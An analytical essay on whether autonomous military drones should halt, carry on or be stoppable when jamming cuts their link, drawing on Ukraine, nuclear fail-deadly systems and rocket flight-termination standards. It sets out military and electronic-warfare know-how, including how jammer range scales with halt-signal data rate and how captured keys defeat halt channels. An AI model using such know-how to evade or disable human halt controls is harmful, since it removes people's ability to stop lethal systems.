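The American defence analyst Paul Scharre is closely associated with the idea of "human circuit breakers" for autonomous weapons. *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One in April 2015, sets out the argument. In 2003 the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots. The operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it hit any more. Without that access, a malfunctioning or hacked weapon might keep firing until it ran out of ammunition or something destroyed it.

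Testing can reduce this danger, but testers can prepare a weapon only for problems they know about, and an enemy will be looking for others. The article therefore discusses how to limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted, using stock market circuit breakers as a model. On 6 May 2010 an automated trade interacted with high-speed trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value in minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices plunge. A human circuit breaker would similarly let a person halt a weapon that had begun to fail.

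The comparison overlooks that an exchange can halt trading on its own computers, while a drone's owner has to reach it by radio. The article acknowledges that software kill switches work only if the links hold and the weapon still responds to commands. If the weapon is designed to stop when it loses contact, a broken link triggers the halt. This design also helps when the weapon no longer responds to commands, but only if the timer that triggers the stop is separate from the faulty software.

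### A legal minimum

In April 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defences that have to react very quickly.

The group argues that a machine learning system trained on aerial images of Houston may perform badly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different, and still assign high confidence to its mistakes. Operators who are short of time tend to accept whatever the system recommends. The group also wants Congress to act soon, because changing a weapon becomes harder once the military has bought it and come to depend on it. A permission timer, too, is easier to include in a new drone than to add to thousands of old ones.

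The proposal's effect on a jammed drone depends on what the five seconds are for. If a person has to approve each attack, a drone without a link can't fire at all, which is stricter than a ten-second timer. If the person only has a chance to object, the drone could wait five seconds, receive no objection and fire. The group wants semi-autonomous operation to be the default, which suggests that it means approval, but a law would need to make this explicit.

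The Senate Armed Services Committee approved different rules in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. Those mechanisms would not help a drone that had lost its only link, because nobody could control it manually. The draft also urged the military to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It had no legal force because it was only a committee text.

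### Would jamming disarm the force?

If drones stop when they lose contact, an enemy with enough jammers can disable them without shooting any down. This is a practical concern, since both sides in Ukraine have suffered heavy losses from jamming. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and that people expect them to be useful where communications are poor or absent. An article in War on the Rocks argues that such weapons are becoming critical as the United States prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It proposes that people exercise judgement mainly when they authorise force, before deployment.

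Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts much of this, and calls jammed environments the strongest military case for autonomy. But it replies that unintended attacks and escalation are also most likely there, because nobody can recall the weapon. This is a good reason to be careful with autonomous weapons, but it doesn't show that an army is better off with weapons that stop. An army facing an invasion might accept a higher risk of unintended attacks to avoid losing its drones.

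A more practical reply is to limit what the weapon stops doing. A drone that has lost contact can keep flying and filming with its weapons locked, or finish an attack that a person has already approved. It can return to duty as soon as the link is restored. An owner can also avoid relying entirely on weapons that need a link. Defense One recommends a mixture of human and machine decisions, and soldiers on the border could keep fighting while the drones were locked. These measures reduce the harm from a false halt, but they would not protect a border defended only by drones.

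One of the exceptions in the group's proposal is for fast defences. This is understandable, since a ship under missile attack may not have five seconds to spare. But Patriot is also a fast defence, and it shot down two friendly aircraft. The exception is easier to defend where a crew can reach the weapon and switch it off by hand, as the Patriot operators could.

Waivers that let drones keep attacking without contact are a harder problem, because a commander who expects heavy jamming has the best reason to request one. A waiver does make a particular person responsible for letting the drones continue, and it can cover one operation instead of a whole class of weapons. But if commanders requested one whenever they expected jamming, their drones would stop after losing contact mainly where jamming was unlikely.

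## The view that a weapon should carry on when it loses contact

Commanders who expect heavy jamming would want a waiver that lets their drones carry on after losing contact, and supporters of this view would make that the default. They think a false halt is much worse than a chance gap in the patrol, because an enemy that causes a halt has chosen the time and has its vehicles waiting.

Supporters of this view mainly argue that drones that stop when they lose contact are too easy to defeat in large numbers. An enemy with guns has to hit forty drones to stop forty. An enemy with a jammer only has to cover the area they are flying in, and the same jammer would stop four hundred. Armies buy cheap drones in order to win by numbers, and jamming would remove that advantage.

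The enemy would also buy more jammers once it learned the rule. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, gave a related warning, reported by Forces News, that Ukraine's reliance on drones is pushing Russia to develop its defences against them, which include a wide range of jammers. Russia did this even though no rule made drones stop when they lost contact, because most of the drones it faced needed a pilot's radio link to hit anything. A stopping rule would make drones that can work without a pilot vulnerable to jamming too.

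The enemy can also trace permission signals. A control station that sends one message a second transmits 14,400 times in a four-hour patrol. In Breaking Defense's *Picking up the PACE* (2026), the general commanding the US Army's I Corps warns, "Emissions equals target." Colonel Ryan Bell, a brigade commander in the 101st Airborne Division, says in Defense One (2026), "If we talk, we can be seen." If the drones carry on without messages, the station can stay quiet and keep its crew hidden.

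An enemy can also use a control link to take over a weapon. Defense One quotes an observer who saw Ukrainians intercept control links and "drive off with the enemy's system". A drone without a link can't be taken over this way, but its operator can't recall it either.

Finally, false halts can kill people, because soldiers have to hold the border if the drones stop. In Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, the philosopher Erich Riesen argues that a nation has a duty not to expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risks. He was defending autonomous weapons in general, but his argument is also relevant to drones that stop just as the enemy arrives.

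### Officers and developers who want to cut the tether

Some proponents held this view before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Atherton's *To understand autonomous weapons, think about electronic warfare*, Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, expected "active and probably effective interference by the adversary" on future battlefields. So he concluded that machines would be difficult to fly by remote control.

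What Kott expected is now close to a planning assumption. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that connectivity will be "poor or nonexistent" in most future operations. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS calls the link to an operator the "one critical weakness" of today's unmanned systems and warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". CSIS wants the United States to start by experimenting in its own exercises, where a mistake would do less harm than in a war.

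Some officers want more autonomy for reasons that have little to do with jamming. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne complained in Defense One (2025) that a drone ambush takes four soldiers, and he looked forward to the day "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot". Drones that need no pilot would help a short-handed army even without jamming.

Developers go further. Yaroslav Azhnyuk's Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, sells guidance modules for $50 to $100 each. It hopes that a pilot will eventually only need to launch a drone and mark a point on a map. The drone would then bomb its target and return in radio silence. Azhnyuk described these plans for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study based on dozens of interviews.

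The US government also worries that its suppliers could disable its military AI systems. The presidential memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 also required departments to ensure that no company or other entity could do this without prior approval, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). This requirement prioritizes keeping weapons working, but it still lets commanders halt their own drones.

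### What jamming has done in Ukraine

When a pilot uses a small drone's camera to fly it all the way into a target, about 10 to 20 percent of attacks succeed, compared with about 70 to 80 percent when software steers the final approach. CSIS collected these figures in interviews, and people from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. All of them had an interest in the technology's success, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a trial would be.

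If each attack succeeds or fails independently, an army needs fifteen drones for a 90 percent chance of at least one hit at a 15 percent success rate, but only two at 75 percent. CSIS reports a similar reduction in practice, from eight or nine drones per target to one or two.

Jamming accounts for only part of the improvement. Pilots also miss when the video reaches them two or three seconds late, a hill blocks the signal, the target moves, or they are tired or inexperienced. Software on the drone helps with all of these. Highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so for them the gain is closer to a doubling. The software's hits also include strikes within a "reasonable" distance of the aim point, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

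The commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, told CSIS that Ukraine's own jammers frequently interfere with its drones. If those drones stopped whenever they lost contact, Ukraine could accidentally disarm part of its own force.

Electronic warfare has also affected Russia's long-range drones. The share of its Shahed-type attack drones and decoys that Ukraine counted as lost to electronic warfare rose to 45 percent in late 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, cited in Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%*. The count relies on Ukrainian reports, and Ukraine has an interest in showing that its defences work. It also includes decoys, which Russia sends mainly to distract those defences. Most of these drones followed a stored route by satellite navigation, so jamming usually sent them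 off course rather than cutting a link to a pilot.

A weapon that needs no link can still fail under jamming. GMLRS, an American guided rocket, finds its target by satellite and inertial navigation and receives no commands after launch. Its hit rate fell from nearly 70 percent in 2022 to around 30 percent in 2023–24 and often about 8 percent in 2025. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports these figures, which the Ukrainian armed forces gave to RUSI. Russia also learned to shoot down more of the rockets, so jamming caused only some of the decline.

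Ukraine has responded by putting more of the navigation on board. Its defence ministry describes drones that compare roads and rivers below them with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, concludes that Russian jamming has failed to keep pace, and calls drones with such guidance "immune". That is fair for the control link, but jammers can attack more than that link, as they did with the rockets.

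AI guidance has spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, compared with the nearly two million it built that year. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for medium-range ones. A single defence source told Janes that by September 2026 Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of one medium-range model, the Hornet, in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Other units avoid radio altogether by using fibre-optic drones, which make up 70 percent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

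### Finishing an attack, patrolling and choosing new targets

A drone that loses contact could finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen, continue its patrol without firing, or look for new targets and attack them by itself. An army can allow any of these without allowing the others. People often call all three "autonomy", but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that mixing up different kinds of autonomous weapon can lead to dangerous oversights.

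The table applies them to the border patrol, assuming that the link fails when a drone making an approved attack is one kilometre from its target and flying at 100 km/h.

| Behaviour | What a jammed drone does | Longest time it can attack without correction |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing an approved attack | Hits the vehicle that a person chose | 36 seconds |
| Patrolling without firing | Films vehicles as they cross | None |
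| Choosing new targets | Attacks vehicles that it finds by itself | Four hours |

The 70 to 80 percent hit rates come from finishing approved attacks. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, the pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target and locks onto it. The drone then steers itself in, and the pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video, intercepted by Russians, of a drone completing an attack after its signal failed.

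VGI-9 can also carry a drone through a jammed area without attacking anything. The pilot switches on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone leaves the area, where the pilot can search for a target again. CSIS calls this a "fail-safe" because it prevents a crash, but "fail-operational for the mission" would be clearer.

There is much less evidence about drones that choose their own targets. In *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Nover reports that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, said in 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine. More than a year later, Valle (2026) reported in the Norwegian technical press, in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, that pilots still flew drones by hand until the final approach. Valle also judged full autonomy hardly desirable militarily.

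Russia may have gone further. *Defining Autonomy* first says that nobody has fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia's V2U comes closest, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The Hornet is also hard to classify because it can detect, track and attack targets by itself, but the figures from Janes don't show how often a person approved the target first.

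Much of the military case for carrying on after losing contact therefore requires only a drone that can complete an attack on a target a person has already chosen. Such a drone can defeat a small jammer mounted on a tank or beside a command post, because the pilot can choose the target from outside the jammer's range.

Letting drones finish approved attacks isn't enough to defend the border. An enemy that wants to cross will jam the whole valley before its vehicles come into view, so the drones will have no approved attacks to finish. Drones that patrol without firing can record the crossing but can't stop it. If nobody else can stop the vehicles, the drones have to choose targets by themselves. Supporters of carrying on are right that wide jamming creates this problem, but the Ukrainian hit rates don't show how well drones would choose those targets.

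One argument for letting a weapon carry on after it loses contact compares drones with soldiers. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, notes that soldiers who lose touch with headquarters set themselves new tasks that serve its original goal. It proposes this idea, known as commander's intent, as a model for drones with vulnerable communication links. But soldiers can also notice that the situation has changed. They know what a white flag means and can ask a tractor driver where he is going. In another paper, the Modern War Institute (2026) warns that machine learning identifies patterns reliably only in surroundings similar to those it was trained on. A road full of refugees may look nothing like the images used to train a border drone to recognise military vehicles.

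### Perimeter and the letters of last resort

Fail-deadly systems go further than carrying on, because losing contact moves them closer to an attack. The best-known examples are nuclear.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a fuller account, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on Perimeter. In this account, the Soviet military tested the system in November 1984 and put it on duty early in 1985.

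Soviet leaders would activate the system in a crisis. Authority to launch would then pass to a few officers in a deep bunker only if sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and the links to the military leadership failed, both together. The officers could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

The main dispute is whether Perimeter could launch without those officers. Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system and rejected it, but some other accounts describe Perimeter as able to launch automatically. Its current design is secret, though the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service.

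Britain relies on letters that each new prime minister writes to the commanders of the navy's four ballistic missile submarines. A commander is to open the letter only if an attack has destroyed the British government. The possible orders reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgment, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

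The British government acknowledges that the letters exist but keeps their contents secret. It has not published the checks a commander must make before opening one. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that the checks include finding out whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. A commander who has lost contact and completed the checks opens the letter. Because the letter may forbid an attack, the arrangement is fail-deadly only if the prime minister used the letter to order one.

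Deterrence gives a reason for such systems. If destroying Moscow or London prevented retaliation, an enemy might hope to win a nuclear war by striking the capital first. Orders that survive the government remove that hope. (A related fear, that an enemy might disable the missiles, helps explain why the United States has refused to fit its nuclear missiles with devices to destroy them in flight.)

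This reasoning works best if the enemy knows about the system, yet the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich offered another explanation, that Perimeter could calm the Soviet leaders themselves. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait to see whether a warning was false instead of launching at once.

Neither reason applies to the border drones. Their commander will probably survive the jamming, and the state has other ways to respond. Losing a whole government amid nuclear explosions is also a far clearer sign of attack than losing a radio link. A drone that attacked whenever its link failed might punish an enemy for jamming it, but it would also attack when a ridge, a worn-out amplifier or a friendly jammer broke the link.

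Designers could still build a fail-deadly drone without meaning to, such as one that needs a person's approval for every target while its link works but chooses its own targets when the link fails. Jamming that drone would give it more freedom to attack. The forty drones already choose their own targets, so if they carried on after losing contact, they would have the same permission to attack as before, but nobody would be supervising them.

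### Errors and ceasefires

The main objection to carrying on is that the owner can no longer correct a mistake or enforce a ceasefire. Senator Gallego, who raised the danger of accidents with autonomous weapons, has defended the current US directive because it ensures that weapons "allow for termination", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). If a jammed drone carries on, its owner can't stop it until the link returns.

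Recent attacks on Kyiv show what can happen when a weapon carries on after something has gone wrong. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Ukraine's president, says that Russian drones knocked off target by electronic warfare now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). Beskrestnov works for one side in the war. The drones may also have lost their navigation rather than a control link, though that makes little difference to people on the ground.

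A shared software flaw may also make every drone in the patrol prone to the same mistake. If one drone destroys a tractor while the link works, the commander may halt the rest, but without the link the others will go on attacking tractors.

Supporters reply that armies already use weapons they can't recall, such as artillery shells, whose crews are responsible for the decision to fire. The military scholar T.X. Hammes argues in Undark that people are always involved at the beginning, because they design an autonomous weapon and set its limits. This is a good defence of a drone that spends 36 seconds finishing an approved attack, but a much weaker defence of one that hunts for four hours, because the people who set its limits could not know who would be on the road by then.

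A ceasefire is easier to handle, because diplomats can choose when it begins. If the drones can fly for four hours, their owner could stop launching them and have the truce start four hours later. People would die during the delay if fighting continued, and the other side would have to believe that no drones remained in the air. But the owner could keep its promise without contacting any of the drones.

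Refugees can arrive, or software can fail, at any time. Supporters of letting the drone carry on can answer that halting it unnecessarily might lead to more deaths than its occasional mistakes. But if the targeting software goes wrong while the link is down, only limits set before launch, or a separate device that detects the fault, can stop the drone before it runs out of fuel or ammunition.

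## The view that the halt signal should be built to get through

Whether a drone should stop or carry on without a signal matters only when its link fails. Supporters of a stronger channel would therefore put most of the effort into the link. They want the halt function to be fail-operational, so that a stop order still arrives after equipment has broken or while an enemy is jamming the link.

If jamming works one time in five, changing the default shifts 20 percentage points of risk between missed halts and false halts. The shift falls to a tenth of a percentage point if jamming works one time in 1,000, so the choice of default matters little.

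Supporters also point out that stopping a drone takes much less communication than flying it. A pilot needs live video and a steady stream of steering commands, but a commander who wants to stop the drone has to deliver only one short message.

### How a test range stops a missile

The flight termination system is the best-documented channel of this kind. Test ranges have used such systems for decades because a missile that veers off course can soon reach a town.

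Safety officers on the ground follow the vehicle on screens and send orders from a console connected to powerful transmitters. Receivers on the vehicle pass a valid order to devices that end the flight. These may rupture the propellant tanks, shut off the engine, or move an aircraft's control surfaces so that it cannot glide. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US military ranges share with NASA and other agencies, requires a receiver to accept an "arm" order before it will accept "terminate". It also requires termination to be irreversible. Most ranges allow up to a quarter of a second between the order and its effect.

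The missile's flight termination system has its own batteries and has to keep working if anything else on the vehicle fails, so the safety officer can still end the flight if the guidance computer develops a fault. The range's safety staff normally control the console, so the decision doesn't rest with the team that built the missile and wants the test to continue.

Even test ranges may need a default for when the command signal is lost. The standard allows a timer that ends the flight if the signal has been missing for too long. Designers can connect two receivers so that the flight ends if both have lost the signal for too long or if either receives a terminate order. A border drone with the same wiring would keep operating if one radio broke, but would still stop if the order arrived on the other.

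### The published requirements

In Part 417 of the US launch regulations, the FAA's *§ 417.301* and the sections after it require the ground half of the system to have a predicted reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence. This means engineers must be 95 percent confident that it would work at least 999 times in 1,000.

Proving this by trials alone would take 2,995 in a row without a failure. The Range Commanders Council sets the same reliability figure for the equipment on the vehicle, but treats a system as meeting it if the design, component tests and pre-flight checks comply with the standard. The figure is therefore predicted from good engineering practice rather than measured in trials.

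It would still be a large improvement for the border patrol. If the ground system and every drone reach a reliability of 0.999, and failures are independent, all forty drones will stop 96 percent of the time, up from 67 percent when each drone misses one order in a hundred.

Part 417 is stricter about unwanted orders. The chance that the ground system transmits one during a flight must be below 1 in 10 million. No single failure may block a real order or cause a false one, and a backup transmitter must take over automatically if the main one seems to be failing.

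The signal must also arrive with more power than the receiver needs. Part 417 requires about 16 times the needed power (a margin of 12 decibels) in normal conditions and about four times (6 decibels) in the worst case.

The last of these requirements concerns the carrier, the steady radio signal that carries the orders. The Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) explains that the FM receivers then in use lock onto the strongest signal, so ranges typically transmit with kilowatts of power. If the carrier dropped out while operators were switching transmitters, another signal could take over the receiver. Part 417 forbids any gap long enough for an unauthorised transmitter to do this.

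The FAA's Part 450, written to replace Part 417, ties the required reliability to the number of people at risk. The FAA's draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) describes two levels. A launch that relies on flight termination needs a "highly reliable" system if any foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average. If the worst failure would cause between 0.001 and 0.01, a reliability of 0.9 at 95 percent confidence is enough. Below 0.001, the operator needs no such system. The Range Commanders Council's standard remains the benchmark for the higher level. Its June 2025 edition keeps the 0.999 reliability requirement, the 12-decibel signal margin and the rule against single points of failure, with exceptions for simple parts such as antennas. An army could set requirements for its halt channels in the same way, with higher reliability for a drone near a town than for one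 over empty desert.

All of these numbers describe accidents. Engineers can estimate how often a battery fails or a switch sticks, but an enemy looks for the combination of events that the engineers considered too unlikely to matter. Someone who has stolen the right codes can send a false order at any time, however rarely the equipment would send one by itself. A nearby jammer could easily use up the 12-decibel margin over what the receiver needs in ordinary conditions.

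### The terminations of 1999 and 2001

On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a large unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, rolled over and dived into the California desert. It had shut down its engine and erased its classified data, according to Time's *The Pentagon Capers*. Nobody was hurt, but the crash destroyed a $45 million aircraft and the programme's only complete set of sensors.

The order came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 km away. *Innovative Development*, a RAND history of the programme, says that officials at Nellis were preparing for a later Global Hawk exercise and didn't know one was in the air. When they tested the termination code, the aircraft "responded exactly as designed". The person who normally coordinated frequencies at Edwards, the aircraft's home base, was on leave that day.

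The Air Force coordinated frequencies only within each training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. That was reasonable for aircraft that flew low, but the Global Hawk was at 41,000 feet, where the radio horizon is about 460 km away.

Reports disagree about why the aircraft was open to a stray signal. Norris, an aviation journalist who interviewed the manufacturer's programme manager, wrote that a banking turn had briefly cut off a carrier signal that prevented termination. The Associated Press (1999) cited the Air Force's accident board, which said that the aircraft had flown too high to receive Edwards and had picked up the next strongest signal. Flight International, also drawing on the investigation, reported that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating. If so, there was no signal to lose, which is hard to reconcile with Norris's description of a constant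 tone whose loss would send the aircraft home. In all three accounts, the termination order came from a test at another site, and the receiver was getting no signal from the aircraft's own range when the order arrived.

The second accident was on 9 November 2001, when a Strategic Target System rocket, launched from Kodiak in Alaska for the US missile defence programme, destroyed itself less than a minute into flight. In Associated Press' *Alaskan rocket destroyed* (2001), a military spokesman said that officials had destroyed it after losing its data. But NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) describes an inadvertent termination as operators tried to transfer control from the ground transmitter to one on an aircraft. The rocket was on course and working normally. NASA's account is more likely to be right, because the spokesman was speaking within about a day of the launch. The rule about carrier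 gaps is meant to protect such handovers between transmitters.

### Encrypting the order

The Global Hawk crash led the Air Force to look into encrypting its termination links. The Range Commanders Council began a study in April 2000 that compared seven designs. The standard system of the time recognised a simple sequence of three tones. A more secure version used a longer, secret sequence, but did not encrypt it.

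The team chose an encrypted digital message. It identifies the range, transmitter and vehicle, so a receiver can reject an order meant for another aircraft. A counter helps expose forgeries, including recordings of old orders, and extra bits let the receiver repair a message damaged by interference. *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results* (Tow and Arce, 2008) reports that the new system ended the flight of a live missile in October 2007.

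According to *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011), the system had worked in about 80 ground and flight tests without a failure by March 2011. Eighty successes in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, only that its reliability is at least about 96 percent. The version then in use could handle one vehicle per mission and its successor was to handle five, so an army with forty drones would need a system with more capacity.

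Encryption would have saved the Global Hawk if the testers at Nellis had used a different key or vehicle number from the aircraft in flight. If they had used the same ones, the receiver would have accepted the order as genuine. Encryption also makes the system harder to use. Tow and Arce say it requires staff training, locked storage for keys and receivers, and, at NASA, headquarters approval before anyone tests an encrypted receiver. An army would have to do this for every drone, often close to the front.

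### Fail-destruct systems and voting receivers

A 2023 NASA bulletin calls the flight termination system "fail-destruct" rather than fail-safe. The system's designers worked mainly to prevent a failure to fire. On an uncrewed rocket, they can accept a higher risk of destroying a healthy vehicle because an accidental termination in flight threatens neither the public nor the ground crew.

An accidental termination could kill astronauts aboard before their escape system had time to work. NASA therefore requires that no two faults together can set off the charges. The Range Commanders Council also provides for a delay between shutting down the engine and destroying the rocket, so the crew can get away.

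If either receiver can end the flight, adding a second gives the system another way to fire by mistake. To prevent accidental firing, NASA wants several barriers inside each unit and sensors that report when a barrier has failed. Without the sensors, the first failure could go unnoticed and leave the crew one fault away from disaster.

Designers can also use voting among receivers. The table assumes that each receiver misses one real order in 1,000, produces false orders at the same rate, and fails independently of the others.

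| Arrangement | Chance of a missed halt | Chance of a false halt |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two receivers, either can stop the drone | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 |
| Two receivers, both must agree | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million |
| Three receivers, two must agree | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 1 million |

Three voting receivers make both false halts and missed halts rare, which no choice of default can do. But a jammer can still block all three at once, and all three will accept an order sent with stolen keys.

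A border drone also differs from a rocket in that halting it need not destroy anything. If the order only locks the weapons, the commander can unlock them after a false halt. An owner might then reasonably accept a few more interruptions and let either of two receivers stop the drone.

### Why a halt order is easier to protect than video

The Range Commanders Council's study proposed a message format of 64 bits, not counting those for synchronisation and error correction. Only six of the 64 bits give the command. A video link running at 5 megabits per second carries about 78,000 times as many bits every second as the 64-bit message contains.

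A short message is easier to protect because the sender can spread it out. In spread-spectrum radio, the transmitter scatters a slow signal across a wide band in a pattern shared only with the receiver, which uses the pattern to reassemble the signal. Noise from a jammer without the pattern stays scattered, so little of it interferes with the message.

The advantage, called spreading gain, is the bandwidth divided by the data rate. In a band 10 megahertz wide, an order sent at 10 bits per second has a gain of 1,000,000, or 60 decibels. Video at 5 megabits per second has a gain of only 2, or 3 decibels.

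Suppose that, on the border, the commander's transmitter is 50 km from a drone and the enemy's jammer has the same power. Suppose also that the signal, after the gain, must be ten times as strong as the jamming. In open air, the strength of both falls with the square of the distance.

| Signal | Spreading gain | Time to send 64 bits | The jammer wins if it is closer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order, 10 bits per second | 60 decibels | 6.4 seconds | 160 metres |
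| Halt order, 1,000 bits per second | 40 decibels | 0.064 seconds | 1.6 km |
| Video, 5 megabits per second | 3 decibels | Almost none | 110 km |

The enemy could jam a drone's video from well behind its own lines, but to block a halt order sent at the slowest data rate, it would have to bring the jammer almost underneath the drone. A commander could therefore still stop a drone long after losing its video. That is enough to enforce a truce, though without video the commander might not know that refugees had reached the road.

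The slowest order takes 6.4 seconds to arrive, which may be too long if a drone is about to fire. An order sent at 1,000 bits per second arrives well within the quarter of a second that test ranges allow, but a jammer can block it from ten times as far away. An owner could send both, so that the fast order stops most drones at once and the slow one reaches those under heavier jamming a few seconds later.

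The study team for flight termination systems decided not to pursue spread spectrum, so these systems are not evidence that this approach works. The team expected problems with fast-moving vehicles and unstable signals, and the ranges wanted to keep their existing amplifiers. The encrypted system protects against forged orders but still relies mostly on powerful transmitters to counter jamming.

GPS uses spread spectrum but can still be jammed. Its older military signal sends 50 bits per second with a spreading gain of about 53 decibels, yet jamming contributed to the steep fall in the hit rate of Ukraine's GMLRS rockets, which use satellite navigation. GPS signals are extremely weak when they arrive because the satellites are some 20,000 km away. Spreading gain works much better against jamming when the transmitter is 50 km away.

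### Several independent paths

An owner can also send the halt order by several routes, such as a ground transmitter, a relay aircraft and a satellite. For remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the Range Commanders Council requires a termination link separate from the ordinary control link. The control link must also be able to end the flight, but it cannot override the termination link.

The benefit of extra links depends on how independent they are. Three independent links that each fail one time in five all fail together 0.8 percent of the time. If there is also a 5 percent chance that something disables every link, such as a jammer close to the drone, that figure rises to about 5.8 percent, and doubling the number of links to six only reduces it to 5.0 percent. Once an owner has two or three good links, finding out what could disable all of them helps more than buying another.

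Paths differ more if they don't all use radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass thread that carries commands from its operator and video back. Radio jamming doesn't affect this link, which is why Ukraine's National Guard uses so many of these drones. For a short attack, the fibre is an excellent halt channel because the operator can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment.

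A fibre-optic link suits the border patrol badly. A drone flying at 100 km/h for four hours covers 400 km, but a small drone can carry tens of kilometres of fibre at most. Forty drones circling over the same valley would also tangle their fibres. If the fibre snags on a tree or snaps, a drone without a radio has no link and needs a default, just like a drone that has lost its radio link.

Fibre may be more useful on the ground. An owner can run buried cables from the control station to several distant transmitters. The commander's signals then reach the antennas without any radio transmission from the station, and an enemy that destroys one antenna does not hit the crew or the other antennas.

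### When the order still fails

Spreading gain cannot protect a drone from a jammer that gets close enough. In the example above, a jammer with a hundred times the commander's power could block the slowest order from 1.6 km away. The enemy vehicles the drones are sent to attack could carry such jammers, so the channel would be weakest where the drones are firing.

The enemy can also destroy the transmitters. Transmitters on test ranges stand on friendly ground and don't come under fire, but in a war their constant carrier would make them easy to find. If the receivers accept only authenticated orders, the owner can drop the constant carrier and keep the transmitters quiet until it needs to halt the drones. But it then has to send occasional test messages to check that the drones can still receive its signal, and the enemy can trace those messages.

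Hills block many radio signals. Over flat ground, a transmitter on a 30-metre mast can reach a drone about 64 km away flying at an altitude of 100 metres, but a ridge between them may cut the link. A relay aircraft can see over the ridge, though the enemy may shoot it down. A satellite is harder to destroy, but one in geostationary orbit is about 720 times as far away as a transmitter at 50 km. With the same power and antennas, its signal would arrive about 500,000 times weaker, a loss of 57 decibels that would cancel nearly all of the spreading gain. Satellites recover part of this loss by aiming narrow beams.

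Radio is almost useless for sending a halt signal under water, because seawater absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance. Sound travels farther, but it takes about seven seconds to cover 10 km, and an enemy can drown it out too. Some torpedoes trail a wire to the submarine that fired them. Like the drone's fibre, the wire can carry the signal but can also break.

Improving the signal doesn't protect against captured keys. An enemy with the right keys can send its own halt order by whichever path is easiest, and a channel designed to get through jamming will deliver that order just as reliably as the commander's. Giving each drone its own key limits the damage when one crashes behind enemy lines, since its key will not stop the other thirty-nine. The control station still needs the means to stop all forty, so an enemy that captures the station's keys can stop the whole patrol.

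## The view that limits should be set before launch

An enemy with stolen keys can send orders that a drone will obey, so some people would store certain stopping rules where no message can change them. Before launch, the owner could program a border drone to lock its weapons after four hours, at the edge of a mapped area, when its fuel runs low, or after its second attack.

A jammer can neither extend nor shorten the four hours. The clock still runs out if a drone crew rejects a truce and keeps sending valid "continue" messages, which would keep a permission timer from expiring.

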